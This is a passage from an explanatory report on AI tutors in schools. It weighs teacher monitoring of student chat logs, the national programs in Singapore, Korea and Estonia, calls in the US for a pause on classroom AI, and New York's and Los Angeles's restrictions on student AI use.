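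The mock-up used fictional students, so it couldn't show how real students would react to being watched. They might hold back, as many students say they do when schools monitor them. One student interviewed valued the chatbot because she could ask it everything she didn't understand. If her teacher reads her questions, she may move them to a private account, where no teacher can help. The three students who admitted copying were talking to researchers, and might have been less open with the person who marks their work.

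Reading the whole log is also impractical. If 25 students each have 15 exchanges with a chatbot in a lesson, a teacher who spends ten seconds on each exchange needs more than an hour. In practice the teacher would rely on a summary or an alert, so a second program would be used to assess the students. Software that flags copying can't easily distinguish a student who hands in the chatbot's paragraph from one who pastes it into her notes to argue with it.

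Teachers can detect overreliance on AI without reading students' chats by checking what students can do alone. Kosar and colleagues did this with oral defenses and a paper exam. Questioning 25 students for four minutes each takes 100 minutes, but a short written question at the start of the next lesson takes five. The answers show whether students have learned the material, which teachers can only infer from chat logs.

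Logs are still useful for finding out why a student is stuck, or whether the tutor gave her wrong information. A sensible compromise would be for the school to record only assigned work, tell students who can read the logs, show the teacher a class summary, open an individual chat only for a stated reason, and delete the records at the end of the term. The OECD recommends monitoring but does not set limits like these, and nobody seems to have tested whether students speak more freely under them.

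### What have Singapore, Korea and Estonia measured?

Three countries have tried to put such ideas into practice nationally. Singapore's education ministry runs a learning platform where teachers can limit how many messages a student exchanges with the AI and can read the log. Korea commissioned AI textbooks from publishers, and Estonia is giving upper secondary students a chatbot designed for learning.

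| Country | What the figures measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Teachers who used AI of any kind in the past year | 75% in 2024 |
| Korea | Students' use of the AI textbooks, March to May 2025 | 8.1% used them on more than 10 days, and 60% never logged in |
| Estonia | Students' use of the learning app, March 2026 | 7,700 accounts, just under half of them active each week |

None of these figures measures learning. Singapore's figure, from TALIS, shows that its teachers have adopted the technology, but not that message limits or visible logs help students.

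**Korea** has the most reliable data because state auditors, not the ministry or the publishers, collected them. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*, the Board of Audit and Inspection found in December 2025 that the education ministry had decided in seven internal meetings to introduce AI digital textbooks. It had not asked students, parents or teachers whether to do so, and had not run a pilot. Publishers got the main technical standards about three months after the ministry opened the evaluation process, and some had to redesign their systems.

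The ministry at first planned to make the textbooks compulsory, but in January 2025 it let schools decide whether to use them that year. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that the National Assembly took away their status as official textbooks in August. Schools can still use them as supplementary material. The ministry had estimated that subscriptions would cost 336 billion won in 2025 and more than 1 trillion won in 2028.

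The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers in pilot schools. They found that 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them, most often because they thought the textbooks were little more than digital copies of the paper ones. The OECD describes the same products as adaptive tutors that offer dialogue and tell teachers about students' misconceptions. These descriptions may both be accurate if the adaptive features existed but were poor or hard to find. The OECD's account of Korea mentions neither the low use nor the audit, which came out a month before the Outlook.

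Korea's experience is therefore weak evidence on whether AI tutors work, since most students never opened one. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* refers to a quasi-experimental evaluation, which compares users with similar non-users without assigning them by chance. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because so few students used the tutors regularly and schools could opt out. In a report republished by Scroll.in, Lee Bohm, a former adviser to Seoul's education office, says schools should try AI in homework or practice before bringing it into lessons. That may suit a tutor that withholds answers, but in the Türkiye trial a plain chatbot did harm when students used it for practice.

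**Estonia** began its AI Leap program in 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers. The state pays half the cost and private companies pay the rest, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. OpenAI is among the companies involved. Teachers got training and general-purpose tools before the students got their own app, and they meet in study circles to learn from each other. Euronews (2026) reports that one of the program's aims is to prevent "lazy AI use."

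About 900 students tested the app in late 2025, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written partly with AI. It says they liked that the app asked them questions instead of giving answers, and that the company did not train its model on their conversations. These findings seem to come from the program itself, not an independent evaluation. If all 7,700 accounts belonged to the 20,000 students, roughly one student in five was using the app each week two months after its national release. AI use was already widespread among Estonian students, so many were probably still using ordinary chatbots.

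In that case study, Apolitical says nobody yet knew whether students learned more. A trial was under way, with findings due later in 2026. The program is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according to a November notice on Eurydice's *Estonia* page. Estonia has avoided Korea's main mistakes by training teachers first and testing the app before its release. But it must have planned the expansion with little or no evidence about results.

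### The case for keeping AI out of classrooms

Parents' groups in the United States argued in 2026 that schools should not experiment on this scale. In April, Fairplay and its allies called for a five-year pause on all generative AI that students use in school, from preschool to grade 12. *Doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than 250 experts and organizations supported the call. In New York, nearly 2,000 people signed a petition for a two-year moratorium, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, teachers, students and advocates rally at City Hall for a moratorium*.

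Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) lists many dangers, including lost thinking skills, emotional dependence on chatbots and the collection of intimate data. Its best argument is that products should be shown to be safe and effective before children use them. Companies sell them on their potential, and schools have no independent body that checks them first. The coalition wants outside audits, a public register of products in use and a vetting process for new ones. It also warns that poorer schools will get AI tutors while richer ones keep human teachers, which the favorable trials don't rule out.

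Other parts of the case are weaker. Fairplay cites the Outlook to claim that students with AI tutors do worse on tests even when the tutor withholds answers, but in the Türkiye trial, students with that kind of tutor did about as well as classmates without AI. The coalition also demands proof of "absolute safety," a standard that textbooks and school trips couldn't meet either. It wants evidence of better learning before students may use the tools, but researchers can't produce that evidence unless some students use them. A pause that exempted well-run trials would avoid this problem.

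The call makes no exception for assistive technology. It warns that autistic and other neurodivergent students face extra risks if they depend on chatbots for social skills. That is a reasonable concern about one use, but it doesn't justify taking away a program that describes pictures to a blind student. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, made a similar objection to sweeping bans in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), pointing to students with special needs and students learning English.

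The two largest American school districts restricted student use of AI within hours of each other around the start of September. Los Angeles banned AI on school devices for all students for the 2026–27 school year. New York City banned student use of generative AI up to grade 8, which affects about 600,000 children, and limited it in high schools. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* exempts assistive technology in a student's IEP or 504 plan in every grade, and promises students with disabilities continued access to other tools they need. Richard Buery, who heads the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity, was therefore wrong to criticize the New York policy as a ban "without exceptions," as quoted in Route Fifty's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). A child whose dyslexia has not been identified may still miss out on these tools.

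New York's policy is close to the OECD's three stages, but it specifies ages. Younger students work without generative AI. High school students take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, and their schools can apply for one or more of five pilots with approved tools. Students use these tools only briefly, with 15 minutes a week for the writing tool Quill and 20 minutes for the mathematics tool Edia, which they may use only in class. Students in career programs may use other AI tools under supervision. Staff may use AI for planning, but not for grading, monitoring behavior or making decisions about students.

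The age limit fits the evidence fairly well. The English trials of LearnLM and Medly involved students of about 13 to 15, and Tutor CoPilot, which researchers tested with younger children, never wrote to them directly. A ban up to grade 8 therefore gives up few demonstrated benefits. The ban doesn't cover the Calcularis math games, which did well in a trial with younger children. The games would fall under the separate limits on screen time, unless a child's plan includes them.

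Enforcing a ban is a problem everywhere. Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that companies now build AI into so many products that a full ban is technically very difficult. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a student searches the web on a school laptop. A school ban also doesn't apply at home. Most 15-year-olds already use AI for schoolwork, and if their school never discusses it, they have to work out the difference between a hint and an answer by themselves. Parents who support a pause can fairly reply that a teacher can explain that difference without giving every child an account.

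A coalition of students, parents, staff and experts will recommend New York's next steps in April 2027. The district says it is developing "a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Since schools have to apply, those that take part will probably have more enthusiastic teachers than the rest, so a simple comparison of results would count the teachers' effect as part of the software's. If more schools apply than the district can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and give students at all the schools that applied the same test, without AI, at the end of the year.
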